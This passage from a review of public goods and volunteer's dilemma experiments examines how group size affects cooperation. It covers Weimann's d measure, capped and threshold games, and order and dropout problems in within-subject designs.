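where n is the number of members. The term 1/n is the MPCR at which a contributed token returns exactly one token to the group, so that the group neither gains nor loses. d is the amount by which the actual MPCR exceeds this. It also equals the group's net gain from one token divided by the number of members. With an MPCR of 0.04, a token contributed in a group of 30 returns 1.2, a gain of 0.2, and 0.2 divided by 30 is about 0.007. In a group of 100 the token returns 4, a gain of 3, and d is 0.03.

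They treat d as a stand-in for salience, meaning how obvious it is to members that everyone would be better off if everyone contributed. They propose that people cooperate only if they see this and think the others see it too. They predict that contributions rise with d, but by less and less as d gets larger, because a gain that is already obvious can't become much more obvious.

| Members | d at MPCR 0.04 | d at MPCR 0.3 | d at MPCR 0.75 |
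|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no dilemma | no dilemma | 0.25 |
| 4 | no dilemma | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 10 | no dilemma | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| 40 | 0.015 | 0.275 | 0.725 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.299 | 0.749 |

The effect of size fades as groups grow because 1/n shrinks towards zero, and d never exceeds the MPCR. At an MPCR of 0.3, going from 4 members to 10 adds 0.15 to d, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.009.

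The arithmetic alone doesn't explain why size should matter less at a higher MPCR, since going from 4 members to 10 adds the same 0.15 at 0.75 as at 0.3. The explanation also needs the second prediction. At an MPCR of 0.3, the gain rises to 0.2 from 0.05, which people might barely notice, while at 0.75 it rises to 0.65 from 0.5, which they can hardly miss. If contributions have already levelled off by a gain of 0.5, the extra 0.15 has no effect.

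Weimann and colleagues thought of d after seeing their first results, then ran eight new combinations of group size and MPCR to test it. Groups of 100 with an MPCR of 0.02 and groups of 20 with an MPCR of 0.06 both have a d of 0.01, so they should contribute about the same. Over ten rounds, the large groups gave 13.4 percent and the small ones 12.0 percent. The gap was wider at the start, when they gave 32 and 25 percent.

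The equation that best described the group averages was

share contributed = 0.091 + 4.52d − 25.2d²

The equation predicts contributions of 13 percent when d is 0.01 and 20 percent when d is 0.03. The prediction peaks at 29 percent when d is about 0.09, then falls. A group of 10 with an MPCR of 0.3 has a d of 0.2. The equation predicts slightly less than zero for such a group, but Isaac and Walker's groups contributed 29 percent under those conditions. The equation is a good summary of how German students behaved when d was between 0.003 and 0.125, but only the general shape of its prediction is useful for other experiments.

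### Rival measures

Two simpler measures could serve the same purpose. One is the group return, and the other is 1 divided by the group return, which gives the smallest share of members who must contribute everything for the contributors to end up no worse off than if nobody had contributed. With an MPCR of 0.04, 25 full contributors are enough to break even in a group of any size. They make up 83 percent of a group of 30 but only 25 percent of a group of 100.

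Weimann and colleagues ran twelve sets of regressions to compare the measures. Versions of d fitted best in ten, and the break-even share fitted best in the other two, which used each individual's first-round contribution. Those two results deserve some weight because first-round choices are the only ones that other members' behaviour hasn't yet influenced.

The break-even share depends only on the group return, so d can be distinguished from its alternatives by comparing groups with the same group return but different MPCRs. In the German data, the group return was 3.6 both in groups of 30 with an MPCR of 0.12 and in groups of 60 with an MPCR of 0.06. The value of d was twice as high in the groups of 30, but they gave 25.6 percent and the groups of 60 gave 26.0 percent. Three other combinations had a group return of 1.2, and their average contributions were between 10.3 and 12.0 percent.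 In groups of 20 or more, then, the group return predicts contributions very well. The groups of eight do not fit this pattern, because they gave twice as much as groups of 100 with an MPCR of 0.02, which had the same group return of 2.

The older experiments are also evidence against the idea that the group return determines how much people contribute. A group of 10 with an MPCR of 0.3 and a group of 4 with an MPCR of 0.75 both get a total return of 3 from each token contributed. In the 1988 experiment, the groups of 10 contributed 29 percent of their tokens and the groups of 4 contributed 50 percent. Isaac and colleagues found a similar gap, 26 percent against 43 percent, and concluded that the group return couldn't fully explain contributions.

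To explain their results, the experimenters considered a person who contributes one token in the hope that others will follow, and calculated how much each of the others would have to give, on average, for that person to break even. With an MPCR of 0.3, the contributor loses 0.7 of the token after their own return, so the others must contribute 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 tokens, between them. That is 0.78 each in a group of 4, 0.26 in a group of 10, and 0.02 in a group of 100. With an MPCR of 0.75, even a group of 4 needs only 0.11 each. The required amount therefore varies most among small groups with low returns, which is roughly where contributions differed. This reasoning also led the experimenters to test an MPCR of 0.03 in groups of 40, where each of the others would have to give 0.83. Contributions were low, as they had predicted.

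*Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* (Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues, 2019) suggests the opposite. It compared a group of 100 with a group of 1,000. Each player had 10 points a day for 14 days and could contribute any even number of them. Reviews list this among the studies of group size, but the MPCR wasn't constant. It was 0.1 in the smaller group and 0.01 in the larger, so each point contributed returned 10 to the group in both. This made d 0.009 in the larger group, compared with 0.09 in the smaller. If the German equation held here, contributions would have been 13 percent instead of 29.

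The two groups were indistinguishable. People in both gave about half of their points at first, and contributions declined slowly. We would expect this if cooperation depended on the group return or the break-even share, and it fits poorly with d. However, there was only one group of each kind, and people who stay in a two-week online experiment and decide once a day may not behave like students in a ninety-minute session.

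Pereda and colleagues also found that feedback could matter more than size. In some other groups of 100, participants saw a chart of how many people had given each amount instead of the average contribution. By the sixth day, most choices in these groups were to give everything or nothing. Participants in Nottingham saw each member's contribution, whereas those in Germany saw only an average, so a difference between these two experiments could easily come from the feedback.

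### Where the measure fails

The Nottingham experiment is the hardest test for d. At an MPCR of 0.75, d rises from 0.25 in a pair to 0.625 in a group of eight, but average contributions over ten rounds fell by 23 points. Because d increases with group size, it can explain why contributions rise or level off, but not why they fall. Weimann and colleagues describe this result as no significant effect of size, and add in a footnote that the effect became negative in later rounds. Their description fits the first round, where contributions were flat, as d predicts, but not the ten-round average. At best, d explains how willing people are to contribute at the start, and something else has to explain how well a group sustains cooperation.

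The 1994 results partly fit the predictions based on d. At an MPCR of 0.75, contributions hardly varied with group size, as expected if they level off at high values of d. At 0.3, contributions rose more where d rose less. Going from 4 members to 10 raised d by 0.15 and contributions by 8 points, while going from 10 to 40 raised d by half as much but contributions by 18 points. The experiment with the general public fits loosely. Contributions rose modestly with group size, but the rise from 40 members to 100 was not much smaller than the rise from 10 to 40, whereas d implies that most of the rise should come before 40.

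Predictions based on d also fail at the start of play, where they should be most accurate. In the constant-MPCR part of their work, Gächter and Marino Fages had 936 people make one contribution in a group of 3 or 9, at an MPCR of 0.4 or 0.8. At 0.4, moving from 3 to 9 members raises d from 0.07 to 0.29 and triples the group return. People gave more at the higher MPCR but not in the larger groups. Barcelo and Capraro, whose participants also decided only once, found more cooperation in groups of 40 than in groups of 4. One difference is that Gächter and Marino Fages had people fill in a contribution schedule before making their choice, which could have focused their attention on the average contribution rather than the number of members.

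It is also unclear whether d measures what it is supposed to, because it is calculated from the payoffs rather than from what participants noticed. Someone who fully understands that cooperation pays may give more in a larger group because each token helps more people, and someone else may give more because a smaller share of the group has to contribute for contributors to break even. In either case, contributions would rise with d when the MPCR is fixed.

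### Pooled results

Before most of these experiments, Zelmer (2003) pooled the results of 27 public goods experiments. Nosenzo and colleagues report that Zelmer found a positive effect of group size, significant only at the 10 percent level. A weak average effect is about what one would expect if size raises contributions at a low MPCR and leaves them unchanged or lowers them at a high one. But one can learn little about either case from the average, which could change if more of the pooled experiments had a high MPCR, even if people behaved the same way.

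Differences in procedure also complicate comparisons across laboratories, including some of the evidence that Weimann and colleagues offer for d. In the averages they collected from earlier small-group experiments, groups of 10 gave about 30 percent at an MPCR of 0.3 and 54 percent at 0.375, with little further change when the MPCR doubled, which looks like the levelling off they predict. The jump from 30 to 54 percent may have as much to do with procedure as with the higher MPCR, because the 54 percent is Carpenter's figure, from groups whose members changed every round, while the 30 percent comes mostly from groups that stayed together.

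Comparisons within a single experiment avoid this problem, but few exist. The Cooperation Databank, a collection of cooperation studies (Spadaro et al., 2022), holds 137 published papers on public goods games in which people could choose how much to give and the experimenters didn't deceive them. Of these, Gächter and Marino Fages counted only 8 that list group size as something the experimenters varied.

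## Benefits that are divided, capped or dependent on a minimum number of contributors

When the MPCR stays constant as a group grows, a new member doesn't reduce what the others get from each contribution. Many shared benefits don't work this way. A fixed prize leaves less for each person when more people share it, digging a village well deeper adds nothing once it is deep enough, and an open gate needs only one person to shut it. In such cases the reasons for cooperating change as the group grows, and the experiments don't all show the same effect of group size.

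### A benefit divided among the others

Barcelo and Capraro ran their two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person correctly answered four questions about the payoffs, then made one decision. Group members never interacted, because Barcelo and Capraro formed the groups afterwards to calculate payments. Any difference between small and large groups therefore came from what people thought when they read the number of members.

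In the public goods game, the 62 people in groups of 4 gave 3.9 of their 10 cents on average, and the 66 people in groups of 40 gave 6.9. A gap this wide would be very unlikely if group size made no difference (P = 0.0002). The share who gave nothing fell from 48 to 21 percent, and the share who gave everything rose from 31 to 61 percent.

In the N-person prisoner's dilemma, 31 of the 75 people in pairs cooperated (41 percent), compared with 20 of the 78 people in groups of eleven (26 percent; P = 0.0404). This evidence is much weaker. If one more person in the groups of eleven had cooperated, P would have been about 0.06. The true drop could be anything from 1 to 30 percentage points.

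Barcelo and Capraro suggested that the "pure" effect of group size is negative, because cooperation fell when the cost and the benefit stayed the same and rose only when the benefit grew. This conclusion depends on what counts as the same benefit. As the group grew, a cooperator gave less to each of the other members in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in the public goods game. People who care how much they help each person could therefore cooperate less in a larger prisoner's dilemma without disliking large groups.

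The experiment also doesn't show where the drop happens, because it used only two group sizes. Barcelo and Capraro mention one earlier experiment, by Grujić and colleagues in 2012, that kept the cost and the benefit constant while the group grew from two members to five. In that repeated game, pairs cooperated more than groups of three, and groups of three, four and five cooperated about equally. Cooperation may drop when people have several partners instead of one, then change little as the group grows further.

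### A benefit that stops growing

Capraro and Barcelo followed this with their capped game, in which only the first ten cooperators add to everybody's earnings. They recruited 1,195 people, again on Mechanical Turk, and assigned about 100 to each of twelve group sizes: 3, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 50, 60, 80 and 100. The instructions avoided the language of cooperation. People chose between joining "Group A" and "Group B", and read a list of what the members of each group would earn if A had no members, one member, two members and so on.

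Cooperation rose from groups of 3 to groups of 15 and then declined slowly. Capraro and Barcelo fitted one straight line to the results for groups of up to 15 and another to the results for groups of 15 or more. In the first, cooperation rises by 1.9 percentage points per additional member, about 23 points in all. In the second, it falls by 0.18 points per additional member, about 15 points between groups of 15 and groups of 100. Both slopes are significant at the 1 percent level.

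These significance levels are too favourable, because Capraro and Barcelo chose 15 as the turning point after seeing that it had the highest rate. With 100 people per size, an observed rate can easily be off by 5 points. If the true rate were the same at all twelve sizes and close to half, the highest observed rate would still be about 8 points too high on average. Both lines include the groups of 15, so a rate that is too high there by chance makes both the rise and the decline steeper. Such luck is unlikely to account for a rise of 23 points, but it could account for a good part of the decline.

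They also tried fitting a single curve with terms for the number of members and its square. Neither term was significant (P = 0.47 and P = 0.20). This doesn't rule out a hump, because such a curve is symmetrical around its peak and would fit a fast rise and a slow decline badly. But the evidence for the decline then comes only from the two lines.

Capraro and Barcelo expected, on theoretical grounds, that cooperation would peak in groups of 10 and fall in larger ones, since an eleventh cooperator helps nobody. In fact, groups of 15 cooperated more than groups of 10, but the difference narrowly missed significance (P = 0.0588). They suggested that either the result was a false positive, or some people cooperate only when they expect few others to, and these people expected cooperation to drop quickly beyond 10 members.

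A peak at 10 makes sense if people expect everybody to cooperate. Suppose instead that Marta cares about the group's total earnings and thinks each of the others has a 50% chance of cooperating. Her cooperation adds 5 cents to each member's earnings, but only if fewer than ten of the others cooperate. The table shows how much she can expect to add to the group's earnings, before subtracting her own cost of 10 cents.

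| Members | Chance that her cooperation adds anything | Expected addition to the group's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 25 cents |
| 10 | 100% | 50 cents |
| 15 | 91% | 68 cents |
| 20 | 50% | 50 cents |
| 25 | 15% | 19 cents |
| 30 | 3% | 5 cents |

Her cooperation is worth most in a group of 15, which fits the peak, but the calculation fits the decline badly. She would have almost no reason to cooperate in a group of 30, yet the fitted line falls by less than 2 points between 20 members and 30. Many people probably didn't reason this way, or didn't consider the cap at all.

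Some participants may not have understood the game. Capraro and Barcelo asked no comprehension questions, partly because the examples used could have influenced people's choices. They argue that people who choose at random would only hide the pattern. That is true if confusion is equally common at every group size. For example, if a fifth of people pick a group by tossing a coin, every difference between sizes shrinks by a fifth. But the argument doesn't address the chance variation that may have raised the result for groups of 15.

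Each participant faced only one group size, so the data can't show whether anyone would defect in a group of ten but cooperate in a group of fifteen. In a later experiment, the same people played this game in groups of several sizes.

### Fixed group return and fixed MPCR compared

The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game of Barcelo and Capraro differ in more than how the benefit grows. Players make an all-or-nothing choice in the prisoner's dilemma but can choose any amount in the public goods game, and the small group has two members in the first game and four in the second. Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes*, compared different ways the benefit can grow within a single public goods game.

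Wu and colleagues' first study had 820 participants, also from Mechanical Turk. Each participant was in a group of 4, 20 or 40 and decided once how many of 20 tokens to contribute. The groups of 4 had an MPCR of 0.4 and so a group return of 1.6. In the larger groups, Wu and colleagues kept either the MPCR or the group return the same and let the other change. After deciding, participants guessed the average contribution of the other members.

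| Members | MPCR | Group return | Average contribution | Expected from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 13.6 | 11.5 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 1.6 | 11.0 | 9.6 |
| 40 | 0.04 | 1.6 | 12.7 | 10.9 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 8 | 14.1 | 11.0 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 16 | 13.2 | 11.1 |

With a fixed group return, groups of 20 gave significantly less than groups of 4. The average for groups of 40 was between the other two and didn't differ significantly from either, so the results don't show that giving fell at 20 and then recovered. The data fit a modest decline that levels off, but they also fit a real difference in which the groups of 20 came out low by chance.

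With a fixed MPCR, size made no significant difference, even though a token returned ten times as much to a group of 40 as to a group of 4. This contradicts the public goods result of Barcelo and Capraro, who recruited people in the same marketplace and compared groups of the same two sizes. Gächter and Marino Fages also found no effect when people decided once. Wu and colleagues may not have found an increase because contributions had less room to rise. Their groups of 4 already gave 68 percent of their tokens, compared with 39 percent in Barcelo and Capraro's experiment. Low stakes may partly explain this generosity. A token bought a 0.05 percent chance of winning $2, so the whole endowment was worth about 2 cents on top of a participation fee of $1.

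Wu and colleagues also asked people how confident they were that their group could maximise its earnings, and how strongly they felt that members' interests conflicted. When the group return was fixed, people in groups of 20 expected less from others, were less confident in the group and saw more conflict than people in groups of 4. In a statistical analysis, lower expectations accounted for 1.1 tokens of the 2.6-token drop, lower confidence for 0.5 and the greater sense of conflict for 0.3.

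These figures suggest that expectations matter more than the other two, but they don't establish causation. People answered the questions after choosing a contribution, and those who had kept most of their tokens may have wanted to believe that others did the same. Wu and colleagues didn't ask for contribution schedules, so their data can't distinguish people who kept their rule but expected others to contribute less from people who changed their rule.

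### Adding punishment and reputation

The second study had 1,132 participants and kept the group return at 1.6, but people had to contribute all 20 tokens or none. About a third decided anonymously. Others learned that members could punish each other after the decision, and that each deduction point took one token from the punisher and three from the target. The rest learned that some or all members would see their decision and then choose partners for another task, and that anyone nobody chose would be left out of that task.

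Across all three conditions, 77 percent cooperated in groups of 4, 69 percent in groups of 20 and 73 percent in groups of 40. Only the difference between groups of 4 and groups of 20 was significant. The same pattern had appeared in the first study, so Wu and colleagues concluded that they had replicated its result.

The anonymous condition, the one that resembles the first study, offers little support for this. Wu and colleagues report a regression that allows the effect of size to differ between conditions. In the anonymous condition, the odds of cooperating (the number of cooperators for each non-cooperator) were 0.88 times as high in groups of 20 as in groups of 4, and 1.02 times as high in groups of 40. Neither number is distinguishable from 1, which would mean no effect. The decline in the combined figures seems to come mainly from people who knew about punishment or partner choice.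 But the estimates are uncertain enough that the decline in the anonymous condition could have been as large as the combined one.

Both punishment and partner choice raised cooperation when all group sizes are taken together. Wu and colleagues write that they did so "invariably" across sizes, because the differences between sizes weren't significant. The next table, calculated from their regression, shows how much each multiplied the odds of cooperating.

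| Members | Partner choice | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

Punishment appears to raise the odds about twice as much in groups of 4 as in the larger groups. The P values for the difference from groups of 4 are 0.11 for groups of 20 and 0.08 for groups of 40. The difference could be due to chance, but the study provides no evidence that punishment works equally well at every size.

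Wu and colleagues raise a further doubt about the groups of 40 in both studies. Cooperation was high compared with earlier experiments, and they speculate that less cooperative people were more likely to quit the survey when they read that they were in a very large group. If so, the people left in the groups of 40 were more cooperative to begin with, which would hide a negative effect of group size. Wu and colleagues had no data on those who dropped out.

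### When one helper is enough

Even a person who cares only about money may contribute in the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985. Suppose a storm blows open the gate of Marta's garden club. Any member could walk over and shut it, but if nobody does, deer will eat everyone's vegetables.

Suppose each member gains b if at least one person volunteers, and each volunteer loses c, which is smaller than b. If Marta volunteers, she gets b − c for certain. If she stays at home, she gets b unless all n − 1 others stay at home too. If each of the others independently stays at home with probability q, they all do so with probability qⁿ⁻¹, so staying at home is worth b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹) to her on average.

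The game has n equilibria in which one particular member volunteers and the rest stay at home, but members who can't talk to each other have no way of settling who it should be. There is only one equilibrium in which everybody behaves alike. If staying at home were the better choice, they would all stay at home, and then it would pay to volunteer. If volunteering were better, they would all go, and then it would pay to stay at home. So the two choices must be worth the same:

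b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

If shutting the gate costs a quarter of what it saves each member (c/b = 0.25), each person volunteers with probability 75 percent in a pair, 50 percent in a group of three, 29 percent in a group of five and 1.4 percent in a group of a hundred.

Even entirely selfish people must therefore use a different strategy at each group size to be in equilibrium. If everyone in a group of twelve still volunteered with a probability of 75 percent, nine people on average would turn up at the gate, and any of them would have done better to stay at home. A model in which players use the same strategy at every size can't have them in this equilibrium at more than one size.

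The players may not be changing their rule, however. In a group of any size, each does best to volunteer if the chance that nobody else will is greater than c/b. Group size does change how often a person volunteers and how often they expect any one of the others to.

A less intuitive prediction is that larger groups fail more often. In equilibrium, the chance that everyone except Marta abstains is always c/b, or 25 percent here. The chance that nobody volunteers is 25 percent multiplied by the chance that Marta also abstains, which rises with group size. Nobody volunteers 6 percent of the time in a pair and close to 25 percent of the time in a very large group.

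### Laboratory tests with one helper

*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested both predictions in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12. Every member received $1.00 if anyone volunteered and $0.20 if nobody did, and volunteering cost $0.20, so c/b was 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. People volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted. But larger groups also ended up without a volunteer less often, contrary to the equilibrium prediction.

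Goeree and colleagues explained this with a model in which people usually choose the option that pays more but sometimes make mistakes, especially when the two options are worth nearly the same. Mistakes pull everyone's behaviour towards an even chance of volunteering. This hardly matters in a group of three, where the equilibrium is already an even chance. In a group of twelve, a few people who volunteer by mistake are enough to secure the benefit for the group. *Application*, a chapter of an online textbook, reanalyses the data with this model and reports nearly the same estimates as the original paper. The table compares these estimates with the equilibrium. The last column is calculated from the estimated rates, assuming people choose independently.

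| Members | Volunteers in equilibrium | Volunteers in fitted model | No volunteer in equilibrium | No volunteer in fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

The estimates describe an average player. Players in groups of the same size varied much more in how often they volunteered than the model allows, so the fall from 67 to 20 percent may not describe any one person.

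Healy and Pate (2009), in *Asymmetry and Incomplete Information in an Experimental Volunteer’s Dilemma*, used the same benefits with 144 students in pairs and groups of six, who met new partners in each of 24 rounds. A random draw in every round set each student's cost of volunteering at 20 or 60 cents. Students volunteered 53 percent of the time in pairs and 31 percent in groups of six. At the low cost, the rate fell from 75 percent in pairs to 50 percent in groups of six, and at the high cost it fell from 31 to 12 percent.

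The pairs with unequal costs had a way of settling who should volunteer. When both students knew the costs, the one with the low cost volunteered 92 percent of the time and the one with the high cost 16 percent. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, the low-cost student would volunteer 25 percent of the time and the high-cost student 75 percent, because each person's chance of volunteering has to make the other indifferent between volunteering and not. The students came much closer to the equilibrium in which only the low-cost student volunteers. In groups of six, several people could have the low cost, and low-cost members volunteered only 53 percent of the time when another member had a high cost. A larger group can therefore lower volunteering by making it less clear who should volunteer.

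*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) tested much larger groups. 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia each made one decision, in a group of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. The benefit was €10, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. The table compares the percentage who volunteered with the percentage in equilibrium.

| Members | Volunteered at €5 | Equilibrium at €5 | Volunteered at €8 | Equilibrium at €8 |
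|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31 | 29 | 20 | 11 |
| 15 | 20 | 4.8 | 11 | 1.6 |
| 39 | 23 | 1.8 | 23 | 0.6 |
| About 100 | 21 | 0.7 | 18 | 0.2 |

People in groups of 3 at the lower cost behaved almost exactly as predicted, but people in larger groups volunteered far more often than predicted. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. Among the groups of 3, a third had none at the lower cost and more than half had none at the higher cost. In the group of 103, about 22 people paid €5 each to volunteer, although one volunteer would have been enough.

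Volunteering did not decline steadily in groups of 15 or more. The only hint of a difference among these groups is the rise from 11 to 23 percent at the higher cost, which could be chance (P = 0.08), as one of the two conditions had only 39 people. Kopányi-Peuker notes that Franzen found a similarly irregular pattern in 1995, with 203 people spread over eight group sizes from 2 to 101. Even if about one person in five volunteers in any group of more than a dozen, the experiment can't show whether these are people who would volunteer at any size, because each participant decided at only one.

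The decline was clearer in the experiments with smaller groups. In equilibrium, most of the decline occurs at small sizes, so a larger drop was expected in these experiments. Their participants also played 20 or more rounds and could learn that somebody else usually volunteers, which Kopányi-Peuker's participants could not.

### When several contributors are needed

If the gate has come off its hinges and takes two people to lift, Marta's help makes a difference only if exactly one other person comes. If nobody else does, she has walked over for nothing, so "nobody goes" becomes an equilibrium, which it wasn't when one person was enough.

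There are also two equilibria in which everyone goes with the same probability. With c/b at 0.25, as before, and no refund for a wasted trip, these probabilities are 15 and 85 percent in a group of three, and 4 and 23 percent in a group of ten. Marta does best to go if each of the others goes with a probability between the two values. Below the lower value, she is too likely to be the only one who goes, and above the higher value, enough others are likely to go without her. Up to a point, a selfish person could therefore help more when expecting more help from others, and would look to an observer like a conditional cooperator.

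There is much less evidence on such games. Kopányi-Peuker describes a 1993 study by Murnighan and colleagues that asked students about hypothetical situations, with no money depending on their answers. In groups of the same size, more students were willing to volunteer when more volunteers were needed, but the effect of group size varied between situations. Many experiments have used real payments and a minimum total contribution, but Croson and Marks's 2000 review of them included no group of more than ten people. In 2018, Kopányi-Peuker still considered evidence about group size in these games scarce.

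## The same people choosing in groups of different sizes

*Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games* (Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez, 2019) used a within-subject design, unlike most of the studies described so far. The same people played Capraro and Barcelo's capped game at eight different group sizes.

### Eight choices over four months

Spanish volunteers played online once every two weeks between October 2017 and February 2018. They played in groups of 40 in the first session, groups of 35 in the second, and so on down to groups of 5 in the eighth. In each session, they made one yes-or-no choice. The payoffs matched those of the original game, with points instead of cents, but the critical mass was 10 for half of the volunteers and 20 for the others. Nobody learned the others' choices or their own earnings until all eight sessions were over.

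Of the 200 people recruited, 163 turned up for the first session and 107 stayed to the end. The main analysis leaves out groups of 30 because a network failure cut that session short and 34 of the 107 made no choice at that size. The table shows how many people cooperated at each of the other sizes, counted from the sequences of choices in the paper. The last column covers only the 46 people who changed their choice at least once.

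| Members | Cooperated, out of 107 | Percentage | Cooperated, out of the 46 who ever changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 37 | 35% | 28 |
| 35 | 34 | 32% | 25 |
| 25 | 35 | 33% | 26 |
| 20 | 29 | 27% | 20 |
| 15 | 25 | 23% | 16 |
| 10 | 27 | 25% | 18 |
| 5 | 27 | 25% | 18 |

Pereda and colleagues used a logistic regression on these choices to estimate how the odds of cooperating change with each additional group member. The coefficient was 0.017 (P = 0.014), so the estimated odds are e^(0.017 × 35), or about 1.8, times as high in groups of 40 as in groups of 5. The raw counts give a slightly lower ratio of 1.6, with 27 cooperators and 80 defectors in groups of 5, and 37 cooperators and 70 defectors in groups of 40.

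The groups of 30 fit the trend badly. Only 15 of the 73 people who chose at that size (21 percent) cooperated. The network failure had removed some of the more cooperative people, but that doesn't fully explain the low rate, because the same 73 people cooperated more often in groups of 25 (27 percent) and 35 (29 percent). When Pereda and colleagues included this session, the coefficient fell to 0.014 but remained significant (P = 0.029).

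### A few people behind the average

Of the 107 volunteers, 52 (49 percent) defected every time and 9 (8 percent) cooperated every time. These 61 people never changed their choice, so the rise in cooperation across the table comes entirely from the other 46.

Even fewer people account for the difference between the smallest and largest groups. In groups of 5 and groups of 40, 83 people made the same choice. Another 17 cooperated in groups of 40 but not in groups of 5, and 7 did the reverse, so the number of cooperators rose by 10, from 27 to 37. If group size had no effect and each of these 24 people was equally likely to switch in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6 percent of the time. The regression gives a clearer result because it also uses the sizes in between.

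Someone who had a rule such as "cooperate only in groups of more than 20" would change exactly once in the eight sessions. Only 12 people did, of whom eight cooperated in the larger groups and defected in the smaller ones, and four did the opposite. The other 34 went back and forth, some changing five times. Roughly twenty people, who each changed at least three times, made about two thirds of all the changes. One volunteer cooperated in groups of 35 and 20 and defected in all the others, which no sensible rule about group size would produce. Many of these changes were probably fluctuation, but Pereda and colleagues never repeated a size, so they couldn't measure how often people change when the group size stays the same.

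Some of the 52 people who defected in all eight sessions may have been reluctant cooperators who happened never to cooperate. Somebody with a 5 percent chance of cooperating each time would defect in all eight sessions about two thirds of the time. Pereda and colleagues compared the sequences with coin tosses, which only rules out people choosing at even odds. A person who chose that way would defect eight times in a row once in 256 attempts, too rarely to explain 52 such people.

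Even so, 57 percent of these volunteers behaved as a single-strategy model assumes, taking the same action in groups of 5 and in groups of 40.

### A cap that few groups reached

Pereda and colleagues found that cooperation rose with group size in both versions of the game, averaging 29 percent in each. They had expected it to peak near the critical mass, but when they added a squared term to the regression to test for a peak, the term was never significant.

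However, so few people cooperated that the critical mass rarely mattered. At the rates in the table, about 14 people would cooperate in a group of 40, about 11 in a group of 35 and about 8 in a group of 25, so a limit of 10 would affect only the largest groups and a limit of 20 would affect almost none. In groups of 5 and 10, the two versions were the same game. Volunteers who guessed about how many others would cooperate were in effect playing an ordinary public goods game with an MPCR of 0.5, where Barcelo and Capraro had also found that cooperation rose with group size. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether cooperation falls once a group has more members than it needs.

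### Size or time

The order of the sessions is a bigger problem. Everybody went from the largest groups to the smallest, so by the eighth session the group had 35 fewer members than in the first, and the volunteers had already faced the same kind of choice seven times. If people had become less cooperative over the winter regardless of group size, the table would look much the same. Li and Noussair avoided this problem by varying the order of their group sizes.

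Of the 12 people who changed their choice exactly once, 7 did so right after the first session, which used groups of 40. Four of them switched from cooperating to defecting, and three switched the other way. They may have been responding to the size of the group, or they may have reconsidered after trying the game once. A first-session effect can't explain everything, because cooperation was almost as high in groups of 35 and 25, but a gradual decline over time could.

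Buso, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Testing isomorphic invariance across social dilemma games*, found that people can change their behavior over time even without feedback. They had 384 students at Luiss University in Italy play two rounds in groups of two or three, and told them the results only at the end. Half of the students stayed with one group size for both rounds, and the other half switched, some from two members to three and some from three to two.

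The experiment was designed mainly to compare two descriptions of the same game. Some students read about a choice between options with listed payoffs, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Others read that they could invest tokens in a joint project, as in a public goods game, with identical payoffs. Buso and colleagues set the MPCR at 0.9 in pairs and 0.6 in groups of three, so the group return was 1.8 for both sizes. Each player earned 240 points if nobody cooperated and 432 if everybody did.

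In the first round, larger groups cooperated less. Students who read about options averaged 59 percent of full cooperation in pairs and 38 percent in groups of three (P = 0.0005). Those who read about investing averaged 42 and 32 percent (P = 0.07). The second round shows that a person's choice can depend a lot on what came before.

| Group in the second round | Description | Played the same size before | Played the other size before |
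|---|---|---|---|
| Two members | Options | 66% | 46% |
| Two members | Investment | 41% | 30% |
| Three members | Options | 60% | 35% |
| Three members | Investment | 34% | 25% |

In every row, students who had switched group sizes in either direction cooperated less than students who hadn't switched. If Buso and colleagues had studied only students who moved from pairs to groups of three, the switch itself, rather than the third member, could have caused part of any drop in cooperation.

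Buso and colleagues tested the switchers in February 2022 and the others in September 2023, after two referees had raised concerns about order effects and sample size. But the two sets of students cooperated about equally in the first round, so the difference is unlikely to come from the students. Pairs also chose among four levels of cooperation and groups of three among only three, so the switchers' options changed along with their group size. The options never changed in Pereda's experiment, but choices can drift without feedback, and an experiment that uses only one order can't separate that drift from the effect of group size.

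Buso and colleagues also asked students how much they expected the others to cooperate. In pairs, students cooperated 11 percentage points less than they expected their partner to. In groups of three, the gap was 19 points (P = 0.008). Lower expectations therefore can't fully account for the lower cooperation in groups of three.

### Dropouts and the wish to be consistent

Pereda's volunteers were paid only if they completed all eight sessions, yet 56 of the 163 who started dropped out. The dropouts can't have created the rise among the 107 who finished, because every row of the table contains the same 107 people. But they could mean that the rise doesn't apply to others.

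To check this, Pereda and colleagues compared the people who left with those who stayed, separately at each group size, and found no significant difference in cooperation (every P value was above 0.2). When they also included the choices that the dropouts had made before leaving, the coefficient hardly changed, at 0.016 (P = 0.008).

These checks are reassuring about how cooperative the dropouts were, but they give little evidence of how the dropouts would have responded to group size. Somebody who left after the second session had chosen only in groups of 40 and 35, so we don't know what that person would have done in a group of 5. The comparisons also become weaker in later sessions, because fewer of the eventual dropouts were still taking part, and a real difference at the small sizes could easily have gone unnoticed.

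The payments may have made people less cooperative in groups of every size. Volunteers whose total score was in the top quarter entered a draw for €50, while average earnings were €8. A cooperator always ends up 10 points behind each defector in the same group, so anyone who wanted to enter the draw had an extra reason to defect. This may partly explain why half of the volunteers never cooperated.

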